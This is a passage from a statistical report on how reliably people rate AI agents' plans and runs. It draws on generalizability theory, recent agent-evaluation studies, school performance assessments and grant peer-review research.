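There are five components instead of seven, because nobody can observe the same plan on two tasks. In *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) illustrates this structure with raters who judged teachers on tasks unique to each teacher. The signal is now $\sigma^2_{p:t}$, the variance between plans for the same task. If the same raters score all of those plans, the difficulty of the task and the harshness of the raters affect every plan equally and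 cancel out:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{p:t}}{\sigma^2_{p:t} + \sigma^2_{pr:t}/n_r}$$

If each plan gets its own raters, or must reach a fixed score, then $\sigma^2_r/n_r$ and $\sigma^2_{tr}/n_r$ count as error too. The task variance $\sigma^2_t$ no longer cancels if someone pools raw scores from different tasks, because all the plans for an easy task will then look good.

The choice between agents and plans can completely change how reliable the same ratings are. When each agent writes one plan per task, the variance between plans for a task is $\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_{at}$. An agent's special strength at one task is therefore noise for someone choosing an agent and signal for someone rewarding a plan. Suppose that plan ratings had the same components as the Californian scores. One rater's score would then have a reliability of

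$$\frac{0.298 + 0.493}{0.298 + 0.493 + 0.000 + 0.148} = 0.84$$

for ranking plans written for the same task. As a way of ranking the agents that wrote them, the same score would have a reliability of 0.32. (The real shares for ratings of AI output may look quite different.) A developer in this position could reasonably train on the ratings of one person per plan but would need many more tasks to say which agent was better.

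If each agent writes only one plan per task, $\sigma^2_{at}$ also mixes lasting strengths with the luck of one run. Brennan describes school studies in which students repeated science tasks, and their ranking on any single task changed considerably between occasions. Agents can also write a good plan one time and a poor one the next, so separating the two effects requires several plans from each agent for each task.

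Shavelson and Webb describe a "principle of symmetry", due to Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal, by which any facet in a study can become the object of measurement. For example, someone choosing raters could make raters the object of measurement and treat differences between agents as unwanted variation.

### When each task has its own raters

A crossed design, in which every rater scores every plan, soon becomes too much work, so a study may instead nest raters in tasks, giving each task its own raters. Brennan compares the two designs for an invented writing test with three essay prompts and two raters per prompt. The coefficient for ranking is 0.74 when the same two raters score all three prompts and 0.76 when each prompt has a different pair. The nested design's coefficient is slightly higher because six raters score each writer's work instead of two, so one rater's liking for a particular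 writer matters less.

However, nested data are less useful for finding the sources of error. If each rater has rated only one task, a rater who is harsh about everything looks the same as one who is harsh only about that task. Brennan therefore prefers a crossed design for the study that estimates the components. Researchers can use crossed data to predict the reliability of a nested design, but they can't use nested data to predict the reliability of a crossed one.

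### Fixed and random facets

Researchers also have to decide how far they want to generalise. They treat the task facet as random if the tasks stand for a larger set, and as fixed if they would use exactly these tasks every time and make no claim about others. In Brennan's writing test, treating the prompts as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 without changing a single score. A writer's particular success with those three prompts moves from the error into the signal. The higher number is fair for an agent that will only ever do the tasks in the study. For a general assistant it is too flattering. (Treating every facet as fixed would make the error zero by definition, so at least one must be random.)

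Test developers rarely draw their tasks at random, and in 1965 Loevinger objected to theories that assume they do. Shavelson and Webb answer with exchangeability: a facet can count as random if the conditions in the study could be swapped for others that might have been used. Ten travel requests could probably be swapped for ten others, but not for ten requests to repair a database.

The questions on a rating form can also be a facet. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang discuss 419 school texts that two raters scored on eight scales, from organisation to punctuation. The scales are fixed if those eight cover everything that matters about a text, and random if they are a sample of the scales someone might have chosen. Separate questions about whether a plan is coherent, feasible and permitted seem closer to the fixed case. Analysts usually average over a fixed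 facet, but Shavelson and Webb caution that this can combine things that should be kept separate. For example, a perfectly coherent plan to spend money without permission would get a middling average that reflects neither how coherent nor how dangerous it is.

### Hidden facets

A facet can distort the results even if it does not appear in the analysis. If a study uses only one condition of a facet, researchers cannot tell from its data what would have happened under another, and the analysis counts that condition's effect on each object as signal. Brennan (2017) calls this "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*.

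Take a study in which raters see every agent's plan as a full numbered list. One agent writes long, orderly lists that look impressive in this format, and would lose its lead if raters saw a two-sentence summary. The framing $f$ never varies, so the variance that the study attributes to agents is really

$$\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_{af}$$

where $\sigma^2_{af}$ is the extent to which agents rank differently under different framings. The reported error is too small and the coefficient is too high. The numbered list may also raise every agent's score by half a point. That would not affect the ranking, but it could push bad plans over an approval threshold, and nothing in the data would reveal it.

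The Californian components show how much a hidden task facet can distort a reliability estimate. If two raters mark the same single task for every student, their scores will again correlate at about 0.84, which many people would report as high inter-rater reliability. That figure is misleading when used to support a claim about the students' ability in science, for which the reliability is only 0.32.

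Repeating the study with a different framing each time doesn't help, because each study still uses only one framing. Every coefficient would be inflated, and so would their average. The remedy is to show plans from the same agents under at least two framings within one study. Brennan suggests that even a small extra study of this kind can be useful.

A single automated judge creates the same problem because it is one rater scoring everything. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) avoids this by varying four facets, including the model, the prompt template and the format. Crossing four facets with the patients produces 31 effects to estimate instead of seven, which limits how many facets a study can practically include.

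### Limits of the method

Shavelson and Webb call the estimated variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory, because they can be far off in studies of ordinary size. They report simulations by Smith in which stable estimates required at least eight conditions of each facet and, for the objects, at least 800 scores. A study with thirteen agents, eight tasks and eight raters would just be large enough. The Californian study had only three raters from which to estimate how much raters differ in harshness. Even with perfect measurements of each rater's harshness, a 95 per cent confidence interval for that variance would run from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times the estimate. Comparisons of three or four agents have the same problem with the variance between agents, which is the component that matters most.

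Small studies can also produce negative estimates, although a variance cannot be negative. The formulas subtract one mean square from another, and the one subtracted may be larger by chance. The 1972 monograph suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero and using that zero in later calculations. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* instead keeps the negative value while solving for the other components and sets it to zero only when reporting. Either way, a reported zero may mean that the study was too small to measure the component.

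Like the intraclass correlation, the standard calculations treat the points on a rating scale as evenly spaced. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an alternative that assumes a continuous quality underneath the ratings, with cut-off points between scores. If a rater almost never gives a 5, the model treats this as a high cut-off for 5s rather than a low opinion of the plan. The model takes more work to fit, but it seems a better choice when raters can only answer "approve" or "reject".

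Errors that all raters share remain invisible here too, because the universe score is itself an average over those raters.

The variance components depend on the population the researchers sampled, so the coefficients, like the intraclass correlation, fall when the agents hardly differ. Brennan notes that some investigators may prefer to look at the size of the error itself. With five tasks and three raters, the standard error of a Californian student's average is 0.36 points, so a student whose universe score is 2 would usually get between 1.3 and 2.7. Researchers can raise the coefficient by choosing tasks that are slight variations on each other, which shrinks the person-by-task component. Brennan advises against this because the scores then generalize less well to the wider subject. If a study rated agents only on their plans for weekend trips, its scores could look very reliable and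 still be a poor guide to which agent should handle someone's tax return.

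## How much do people agree about what an agent planned or did?

Several research teams have recently measured how much people agree when they judge AI agents. Most of the raters judged finished runs with the full record available, so they knew far more than someone who reads a plan before the run starts. Some questions were nearly factual, such as whether the agent completed its task, while others had no agreed answer, such as whether it should have asked the user first. Rating a plan's plausibility is probably closer to the second kind.

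### Did the agent finish, and what went wrong?

A computer-use agent operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes through typed commands. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how such agents recover from their own mistakes. Ten graduate students in AI read records of the agents' runs, with the instruction, every action and the screenshots. They marked each item on a checklist as passed or failed and cited the steps that supported each mark. For three of the agents, a second student independently labelled 30 per cent of the runs. The two students agreed on full completion in 89.2 to 98.6 per cent of cases, depending on the agent, with kappa between 0.77 and 0.88.

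For two of the three agents, these percentages are identical to the ones Hu and colleagues give for agreement between people and an automated judge. That would be an odd coincidence, so one set may be a copying mistake. The third agent's kappa, 0.86, is not repeated in this way.

Judging what went wrong in a run is harder. In *LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026), two PhD-level AI researchers read 185 runs of desktop agents and marked five kinds of failure, such as repeating an action that had achieved nothing or stopping without enough evidence that the task was done. They agreed on whether a run contained any of the five failures in 87.6 per cent of cases (kappa 0.751). For the separate kinds of failure, kappa ranged from 0.615 to 0.792, and the researchers chose exactly the same set of labels for only 63.2 per cent of the runs.

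The first researcher marked a failed recovery in 28.1 per cent of runs, compared with 18.4 per cent for the second, but the second marked misjudged progress more often, in 30.8 per cent of runs compared with 22.2 per cent, so neither was simply stricter. They may have classified the same mistake differently. If an agent misreads an error message and then tries the wrong repair, a rater could reasonably mark either failure or both.

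The two researchers also saw the automatic evaluator's evidence, and their instructions said that a score of zero normally meant something had failed. Nobody has this help when rating a plan in advance.

### Scoring the plan itself

The ratings in *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) are closer to plausibility ratings, because nobody carries out the plans. Language models planned household jobs, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit, and revised their plans as new information came in, for example that the house had no iron or that the user worried about very hot tools. Eight PhD-level annotators scored the final plans from 240 exchanges on eight criteria, using a scale from 1 to 5.

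Only one person scored each plan, so the study does not show how well people agree with each other. The researchers instead compared each person's score with the average score from three language models. On six of the criteria, the two scores matched exactly for at least 60 per cent of the plans. The match rate was below 60 per cent for physical plausibility (whether the tools could have the intended effect) and effectiveness (whether the plan would do the job if every step succeeded). These two criteria probably matter most in judging whether a plan makes sense.

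More than 80 per cent of all scores were within one point of the models' average. That is an easy standard to meet on a five-point scale. If the person and the models all picked 4 or 5 at random, every score would meet it.

There are at least two possible explanations for the weaker match on plausibility and effectiveness. One is that these criteria are harder to judge. Most people can tell whether a house is likely to contain a kettle, but they have to imagine the physics to decide whether its steam would smooth a jacket. The other is that scores on these criteria probably varied more, since Liu and colleagues found that plans often failed on them. If nearly every plan deserves a 5 for safety, a person and a model will match on safety without much skill.

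### Should the agent act, ask or refuse?

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asks the most open question. Pochampally wrote 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the agent proposes to delete a thumbnail permanently. Three unpaid computer-science students decided whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. They were judging whether a step is permitted, which is only part of what someone rating a whole plan might consider.

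Krippendorff's alpha was 0.437 for the four options and 0.543 for the simpler choice between acting and not acting. All three students agreed on 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed on 70, and each chose a different option on the other 7. The students chose "act" about 45 per cent of the time, which put chance agreement on the simpler choice at about 50 per cent, so lopsided base rates cannot explain the low values.

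Twelve pairs of scenarios help to explain the disagreement. The proposed action was the same in both versions of a pair, but the user had asked for it in one and for something narrower in the other. In one pair, the agent moves a meeting after the user either told it to or asked only for a report on calendar conflicts. The share of votes for acting fell from 80.6 to 52.8 per cent when the user had not asked for the action. The net change was one verdict out of twelve for one student and seven for another. These students had very different ideas of how much an agent may do without being asked, and nobody had told them which to apply.

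Carelessness probably caused some of the disagreement. Another twelve scenarios plainly left out a fact that the agent needed, but a majority of the students asked for it in only eight. All ten language models in the study asked for it every time. The students' confidence also didn't reliably indicate agreement. One student gave the highest possible confidence rating to 155 of the 156 scenarios but disagreed with each of the other students on about a third of the scenarios.

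The models' scores also depended on which student's answers they were compared with. Claude Sonnet 5 matched one student's answers 53 per cent of the time and another's 78 per cent of the time. The ranking of the ten models varied less, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between the rankings based on different students' answers. One student's labels might therefore be good enough for choosing between these models, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how often a model makes the right decision.

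### When raters start from the same draft

People sometimes agree closely even on questions that seem open. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Two annotators from a team of four labelled each run with the cause of the failure and three steps: the one with the decisive error, the one after which the agent never recovered, and the one with the first visible sign of trouble. Kappa was 0.83 for the cause, and weighted kappa was at least 0.94 for the three steps. These values are well above most of those that Li and colleagues found for individual failures, although finding the step after which an agent never recovers seems at least as hard.

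The annotators did not start with a blank form, however. Claude Opus 4.6 first drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and both annotators then reviewed the same draft. A shared draft can raise agreement a great deal. Suppose that two people working alone would choose the same label 70 per cent of the time, and that each of them accepts the draft without really checking it on 80 per cent of the runs. If they do this independently, both accept the draft on 64 per cent of the runs and so are certain to agree. Suppose they still agree on 70 per cent of the rest. Their overall agreement is then

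$$0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.70 \approx 0.89$$

These numbers are invented. Zhao and colleagues did not have people label any runs without a draft, so we can't tell how much the draft contributed. It may also have helped for good reasons. The runs averaged about 35 steps, and a draft that points to the relevant evidence could keep an annotator from missing it. Weighted kappa also raises the agreement score for the three steps, because it treats a disagreement between steps 12 and 13 as small.

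But if Claude blames the wrong step and both annotators accept its explanation, they have made a shared error, and kappa goes up.

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) also measured agreement about machine-written text. Language models had flagged possible errors in the work of customer-service and coding agents and explained each one. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, judged whether each flagged error was real and correctly explained. On the 15 runs that all three labelled, alpha was about 0.78. The data scientists had practised on sample runs and discussed the results beforehand, which probably increased their agreement.

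They also had less to disagree about than people who read a run unaided, because they reviewed only the steps that a model had flagged. An error that every model missed could not lower their agreement. Someone reading the Lisbon plan unaided has to notice that step 2 buys the tickets too early.

### Does agreement fall as the question becomes more open?

The table orders the studies roughly from the most checkable question to the most open. It leaves out comparisons between people and models.

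| Question | Study | Raters for each item | Items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent finish its task? | Hu and colleagues | 2 graduate students in AI | 30% of the runs by three agents | Kappa 0.77–0.88 |
| Does the run contain any of five failures? | Li and colleagues | 2 AI researchers | 185 runs | Kappa 0.75 |
| Does it contain this particular failure? | Li and colleagues | 2 AI researchers | 185 runs | Kappa 0.62–0.79 |
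| Is a model's criticism of a step right? | Pisupati and colleagues | 3 data scientists | 15 runs | Alpha about 0.78 |
| What caused the failure? (shared draft) | Zhao and colleagues | 2 of 4 annotators | 1,184 runs | Kappa 0.83 |
| Should the agent act or not? | Pochampally | 3 computer-science students | 156 scenarios | Alpha 0.54 |
| Should it act, ask permission, ask for a fact or refuse? | Pochampally | 3 computer-science students | 156 scenarios | Alpha 0.44 |

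Agreement appears to be lower in studies that asked more open questions, apart from the two that used machine-written text. But the studies also differ in their raters, training, base rates and statistics, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

Comparing two of the rows removes the problem of base rates. Raters said yes about half the time both when asked whether a run contains any failure and when asked whether an agent should act. The two researchers disagreed on 12.4 per cent of the runs, while pairs of students disagreed on an average of 22.6 per cent of the scenarios. The gap is still large, but the researchers were more experienced and had the automatic evaluator's evidence and detailed rules for borderline cases.

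Comparisons within a study are fairer because the same people answer both questions. In the study by Li and colleagues, two researchers reported pointless repetition and stopping too early about equally often, in 22 to 25 per cent of runs. A rater can see repetition in the record, but has to decide how much evidence of success is enough before calling a stop premature. As expected, the researchers disagreed more often about stopping (23 runs) than about repetition (14 runs), but a difference of nine runs could easily be due to chance.

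Agreement dropped much more in a smaller part of Pochampally's study, where two reviewers checked 200 tool calls, the commands an agent issues to use its tools. They agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether a call carried out the intended action, with a kappa of 0.687, but kappa was only 0.173 on whether the call was correct. The second question was optional, and if nearly all the answers to it were the same, that imbalance could account for some of the drop.

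*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a study of phone agents, compared four people's verdicts on 1,090 checklist items with a language model's. The people and the model agreed on every item about whether the agent had tapped or selected the right thing, but there were only 27 of these. They disagreed on 11.5 per cent of the items about opening an app, 15.1 per cent of those about reporting an answer, and 15.6 per cent of a mixed group that mostly concerned meaning. The difference between the app-opening items and the mixed group is small enough to be due to chance. Even if it is real, it may arise because the model is worse at judging meaning, in which case it is little evidence of how well people agree with each other.

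Pisupati and colleagues report that their annotators accepted the best model's location for an error about 88 per cent of the time but its reasoning only about 65 per cent of the time. This gap should not count as further support, because their form did not allow an annotator to accept the reasoning while rejecting the location, so the figure for reasoning could not have been higher.

Agreement probably falls as questions become more open, though by less than the difference between 0.88 and 0.44. All the fair comparisons show a fall, but none of them is strong evidence.

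Some of the openness may also come from the form rather than the subject. When Pochampally gave three language models a written policy on when to act, the models made the right decision in at least 97 per cent of cases. The study did not repeat this test with people, but the students would presumably have disagreed less about the calendar if someone had told them whether an agent may make changes the user did not request.

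Without such a rule, averaging the judgments of more raters can improve reliability. If 0.54 is the reliability of one student's choice between acting and not acting, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.78 for the average of three students and 0.83 for four.

### Experts and lay users

Most of the raters whose backgrounds these studies describe were researchers, data scientists or students of computing, which the people who approve agents' plans at home usually are not. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google used both experts and ordinary users to evaluate a prototype health assistant that analyses data from wearable devices, explains the results and coaches the user. They chose different people for different questions. Data scientists judged 708 plans for statistical analyses, half from each of two agents, while software engineers evaluated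 the code that carried out such plans. A lay user could hardly have judged whether a statistical test suited the data. Judging the plans took 47 hours, or about four minutes per plan.

To evaluate the complete assistant, the researchers had 20 ordinary users and five health coaches rate the same material. It consisted of conversations about health goals for 50 fictional people, with three versions of the assistant. The users produced 3,000 annotations in 500 hours, about ten minutes each, and the coaches produced 750 in 270 hours, almost 22 minutes each.

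This design can show whether lay users agree with each other less than experts do, or agree with each other but apply a different standard. For example, a user knows whether a plan to exercise at six every morning fits around the school run, while a coach knows how often people abandon such plans. The researchers asked each group for its own perspective, so both could be right about the question they were answering.

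If lay users are only less consistent, a larger panel can make up for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user's rating has a reliability of 0.2 and one coach's has a reliability of 0.5. The average of 20 users and the average of 5 coaches would then be equally reliable:

$$\frac{20 \times 0.2}{1 + 19 \times 0.2} = \frac{5 \times 0.5}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.83$$

At the speeds in this study, the users would need about 200 minutes per conversation and the expert coaches about 108, so the coaches could cost less unless their hourly rate is nearly twice as high.

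If the two groups have different standards, adding users only makes the measurement of users' opinions more precise. In a simple average of all 25 raters, the users would have 80 per cent of the weight, so a plan that every coach considered unsound could still get a good score. Reporting the groups separately avoids this and lets researchers check whether users and coaches rank the versions in the same order.

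The same study includes a smaller evaluation of the coaching alone, which would be less useful for this purpose. Thirty-one users each evaluated two coaching agents, and three health coaches rated each of 31 interactions per agent. Agreement can be measured among the coaches, but not among the users if each rated only their own conversations, because no two users would have judged the same thing.

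## How much of the variation comes from raters, and how much from tasks?

Even if all coaches and users ranked the versions of an assistant in the same order, that order might change with a different set of tasks. Nobody appears to have published a study of agents' plans that crosses raters with tasks. The closest study had people rate something much smaller than a plan.

### Three raters, eight language models and a few emojis

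Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had eight language models express the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. For 290 Bangla sentences, three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well the emojis captured the emotion, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every rater scored every model on every sentence, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The models are the objects of measurement, and the sentences correspond to tasks.

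Differences between the raters' averages made up 22.1 per cent of the total variation in the scores, measured as the sum of squares. Differences between sentences made up 18.8 per cent, and differences between models 0.7 per cent. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, while the best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart.

Comparing 22.1 with 0.7 per cent makes the ranking of the models look slightly less reliable than it is, because every rater scored every model and so a rater's general generosity cancels out. The ranking is unreliable mainly because the raters preferred different models. The mean square, which adjusts for the number of things compared, was 11.85 for differences between models and 20.25 for the raters' disagreements about the models.

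Whether the models differ significantly depends on whether the analyst treats the raters as fixed or random. If the raters are fixed, the conclusion applies only to these three people, and the analyst should compare the differences between models with the leftover variation in individual scores, which has a mean square of 0.64. The ratio is about 18.6, which would almost never happen by chance. If the raters are random, they represent Bangla speakers in general, and the analyst should compare the differences between models with the raters' disagreement about the models. The ratio falls to 11.85 / 20.25 = 0.59, and a ratio at least that large would occur by chance 76 per cent of the time. Of the 28 pairs of models, 19 differ significantly by the first method and none by the second. Researchers who average the raters' scores and then run a test over sentences are using the first method, often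 without meaning to.

Dropping one rater changed the winner in two of three cases. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first with one pair of raters and last with another.

Sadab and Sakhawat also ran a decision study. Their design had a generalizability coefficient of 0.336, and they calculated that reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters. With only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough, because extra sentences just measure the same three people's preferences more precisely. The mean squares give a model-by-rater variance of about 0.068, and the variance of the eight models' average scores is about 0.012, so the limit is

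$$\frac{0.012}{0.012 + 0.068/3} \approx 0.35$$

The figure of 27 raters is probably optimistic. It depends on the observed gaps between the models being real, but disagreement between the raters alone would produce gaps of that size. The usual estimate of the variance between models, which subtracts this effect, is negative. If the true variance is zero, no number of raters could produce a reliable ranking. Three raters are also too few to measure how much raters in general disagree, so other studies can't rely on the figure of 27.

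The scores would not be much more reliable for choosing the best of eight responses to the same sentence, which is closer to what training requires. The published figures imply a reliability for this choice of about 0.1 for one rater's scores and a little under 0.3 for the average of three raters' scores.

This is an extreme case because no sentence has a correct emoji, and the paper mentions no training or detailed scoring guide. Five emojis leave little room for one model to do much better than another. The raters also seem to have rewarded different things. Each extra emoji added about a third of a point to one rater's score and less than a tenth of a point to another's, and had no clear effect on the third's. When the researchers compared only responses with equal numbers of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first.

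Plans should differ more than this, since a plan can leave out a step or spend money that the user doesn't have. But people may well have different tastes in plans too, and three raters would be too few to average those tastes out.

### Tasks, when software does the scoring

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 agent runs from a public leaderboard, covering nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools and turns its output into actions). Each run counted as a success or a failure. The results show how much an agent's success depends on the task, but they contain almost no information about human raters because the scoring was mostly automatic.

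The table squares the standard deviations that Hardy and colleagues report. The units are squared log-odds of success, so only the relative sizes matter.

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.61 | Some models do better overall |
| Scaffold | 0.62 | Some scaffolds do better overall |
| Task × model | 0.77 | Models succeed on different tasks |
| Task × scaffold | 1.06 | Scaffolds succeed on different tasks |
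| Benchmark × model | 0.27 | Models suit different benchmarks |
| Model × scaffold | 0.13 | Models suit different scaffolds |
| Benchmark × model × scaffold | 0.30 | Some pairings suit particular benchmarks |

The task-by-model and task-by-scaffold interactions are both larger than the overall effects of model and scaffold. An agent's success on a single task is therefore better evidence of how it handles that task than of how good its model is. But the order of the estimates is uncertain, because the likely ranges for the model and task-by-model effects overlap and the estimate for scaffolds is very rough.

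Adding tasks would do little to improve the reliability of most of these benchmarks. They already contain between 33 and 307 tasks each, and averaging over that many removes most of the task-by-model variance. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Most of the remaining error comes from models that do well with one scaffold and badly with another. Each benchmark uses only two or three scaffolds, which is too few to average out this error, just as the emoji study had too few raters, with three, to average out differences between them.

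Different kinds of tasks help more. Suppose someone wants to rank models on agentic work in general but tests them on one benchmark with one scaffold. With unlimited tasks, the variances in the table give a reliability of

$$\frac{0.61}{0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30} \approx 0.47$$

Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks across all nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

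These variances may not carry over to ratings of plans. An agent can write a sensible plan for a task and then fail to carry it out, so plan ratings could vary less from task to task than success does. They could also vary more if raters know a lot about travel and very little about databases.

### Students, sailors and riflemen

Studies of people have found large task effects for decades. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) compared five sets of scores, including the Californian science scores that Brennan later used. In each set, at least two raters scored the same people on several tasks. The table shows how much of the variance came from people doing well on one task and badly on another, and how many tasks one rater would have to score to reach a coefficient of about 0.80.

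| People | Tasks | Person-by-task share | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pupils | Science, such as testing paper towels | 82% | 23 |
| 105 pupils | Written mathematics | 49% | 15 |
| 120 Californian pupils | Five science stations | 48% | 8 |
| 26 Navy machinist's mates | Engine-room work | 60% | 17 |
| 150 Marine riflemen | Field skills, such as installing a telephone | 55% | 35 |

In all five sets, the effects of raters were zero or negligible. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater might be enough, as long as people did many more tasks.

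Supporters of these tests objected that the tasks were too different from one another, so Shavelson and colleagues tried nearly identical ones. In an electricity exercise, pupils worked out what was inside six "mystery boxes", such as a bulb, a wire or two batteries. The largest source of error was still that pupils solved some boxes and not others, although this figure also includes chance.

Some of the variation that seems to come from tasks may come from the day of testing. Twenty-six pupils did two of the science tasks in May and again in October. Consistent differences in which task each pupil did better on made up 32 per cent of the variance. Another 59 per cent came from pupils who did better on one task in May and on the other in October. Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel raised this problem in 1997, and *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*,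 a later paper by the 1993 team, addresses it.

### Research proposals, which are plans

Grant review is the closest human precedent for rating an AI's plan, because experts judge whether work that nobody has done yet seems worth doing. In grant review, much of the variation in scores comes from the raters.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, re-created the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 25 real proposals. They estimated the reliability of one reviewer's score at zero and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

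However, all 25 proposals had already won funding, and reliability estimates can fall when proposals are similar in quality. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) show this in *When zero may not be zero*, using 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. Across the full set, one reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three had 0.61. When they kept only the applications with the best scores, the estimate dropped to exactly zero once fewer than 69 per cent remained. This probably exaggerates the problem, because they used the same scores to select the applications and to measure agreement, and selecting on a noisy average makes the averages artificially similar. But the basic objection is sound, and it applies equally to ratings of plans from one competent agent.

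In larger studies, the reliability of a single reviewer is well above zero but still low. *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond) used Australian data, and *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) used Austrian data. The largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), began with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The last column of the table uses the Spearman–Brown formula.

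| Study | Proposals | Reliability of one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosheva and colleagues, US biology institute | 72 | 0.37 | 6 |
| Erosheva and colleagues, NIH | 2,076 | 0.34 | 6 |
| Mutz and colleagues, Austria | 8,329 | 0.26 | 9 |
| Jayasinghe and colleagues, Australia, humanities and social science | 687 | 0.21 | 12 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues, Norway | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29, depending on the funder | 8–14 |

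Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond studied the Australian ratings in *Improving the peer-review process for grant applications* and concluded that funding decisions depended substantially on chance, according to Hesselberg and colleagues. A single person's rating of an AI's plan, given without a detailed scoring guide, probably has a reliability close to a grant reviewer's, perhaps 0.2 to 0.4. This is a guess based on grant review, where experts read long documents about uncertain research, whereas most plans for agents are short and some contain obvious mistakes.

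Grant reviewers mostly disagreed about particular proposals, whereas most of the disagreement over emojis had a different source. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviews fell an average of 0.57 points from the mean score for their application, on a seven-point scale. Correcting every reviewer's general harshness or leniency would reduce this distance by only about 1.5 per cent. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1 per cent of the variance in these distances. This is a share of the variance in disagreement, so it is not comparable with the 22.1 per cent for the emoji raters, which is a share of the variation in scores. Reviewers may have disagreed about a proposal because one thought its method too risky and another found it exciting, or because one read it carelessly.

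If plan ratings behave this way, subtracting each rater's average will not help much. A developer would need more raters for each plan, or a clearer question.

Letting raters talk to each other can make their judgments look more reliable than they are. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presents an earlier analysis of the re-created NIH reviews, in which Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Panel members had moved towards one another but not towards a standard shared across panels, so a proposal's score still depended on which panel had discussed it.

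Some studies have found much closer agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among experts who scored applications to a large European Union programme, even before they met. The paper suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. If so, the agreement may not show that reviewers can reliably tell better proposals from worse ones. At one of the four Norwegian funders, reviewers of the same proposal gave closer scores than at the other three, but reliability was the lowest of the four, at 0.18, because the proposals all received similar scores.

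### Why trained scorers agree and grant reviewers don't

A scoring guide, or rubric, settles many disagreements before anyone sees the work. The Marine Corps tests broke each task into as many as 36 steps, and retired non-commissioned officers marked each step right or wrong. Two raters with quite different ideas of what makes a good rifleman could still agree on whether someone had connected a telephone.

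Grant reviewers have to make more of these decisions themselves. Three of the Norwegian funders used the same criteria from 2019 (excellence, impact and implementation), but these names don't specify how many points a proposal should lose for a small sample. One of the researchers behind the NIH study, quoted in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), said that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score.

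Raters can also agree about open-ended work if they share a standard. In one of the mathematics tasks, pupils had to describe a green rectangle, one inch by five, so that a friend on the telephone could draw it. Two raters scored the descriptions on a six-point scale from "off track" to "outstanding", without a list of steps to check. Rater effects were still negligible, probably in part because the raters knew what the rectangle looked like. People who review grant proposals, or read an agent's plan before it runs, have to imagine results that don't exist yet.

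Part of the contrast comes from who counts as a rater. Shavelson and colleagues count only people who could be trained to score reliably, and this definition partly accounts for the small rater effects. A company that asks its ordinary users to approve plans can't select its raters this way.

Expertise does not seem to replace a shared standard. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of a subject disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15 per cent of the average, although they had expected the opposite. The experts may have noticed more things to argue about, or they may have received the more complicated proposals.

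These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a rubric or of training, because the school tests differ from grant review in many other ways, including how much the quality of the work varied. Few experiments have tested either effect directly. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a Cochrane review, a systematic survey of medical evidence, that found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers and no clear evidence that any method works.

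A detailed rubric would very likely make raters agree more about the Lisbon plan. They could check whether the plan stays under £700, whether it compares hotels before buying tickets, and whether the user has accepted nonrefundable fares. But if the rubric left out baggage fees, the raters would probably all still miss them.

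## Would the same person give the same rating again?

A rater who gives the Lisbon plan a 4 today might give it a 3 next month. Checking this requires showing the rater the same plan again.

A rater's second score can differ from the first for several reasons. Suppose a rater scores four travel plans twice, a month apart, and plans C and D involve nonrefundable bookings. The table gives invented first scores and three possible sets of second scores.

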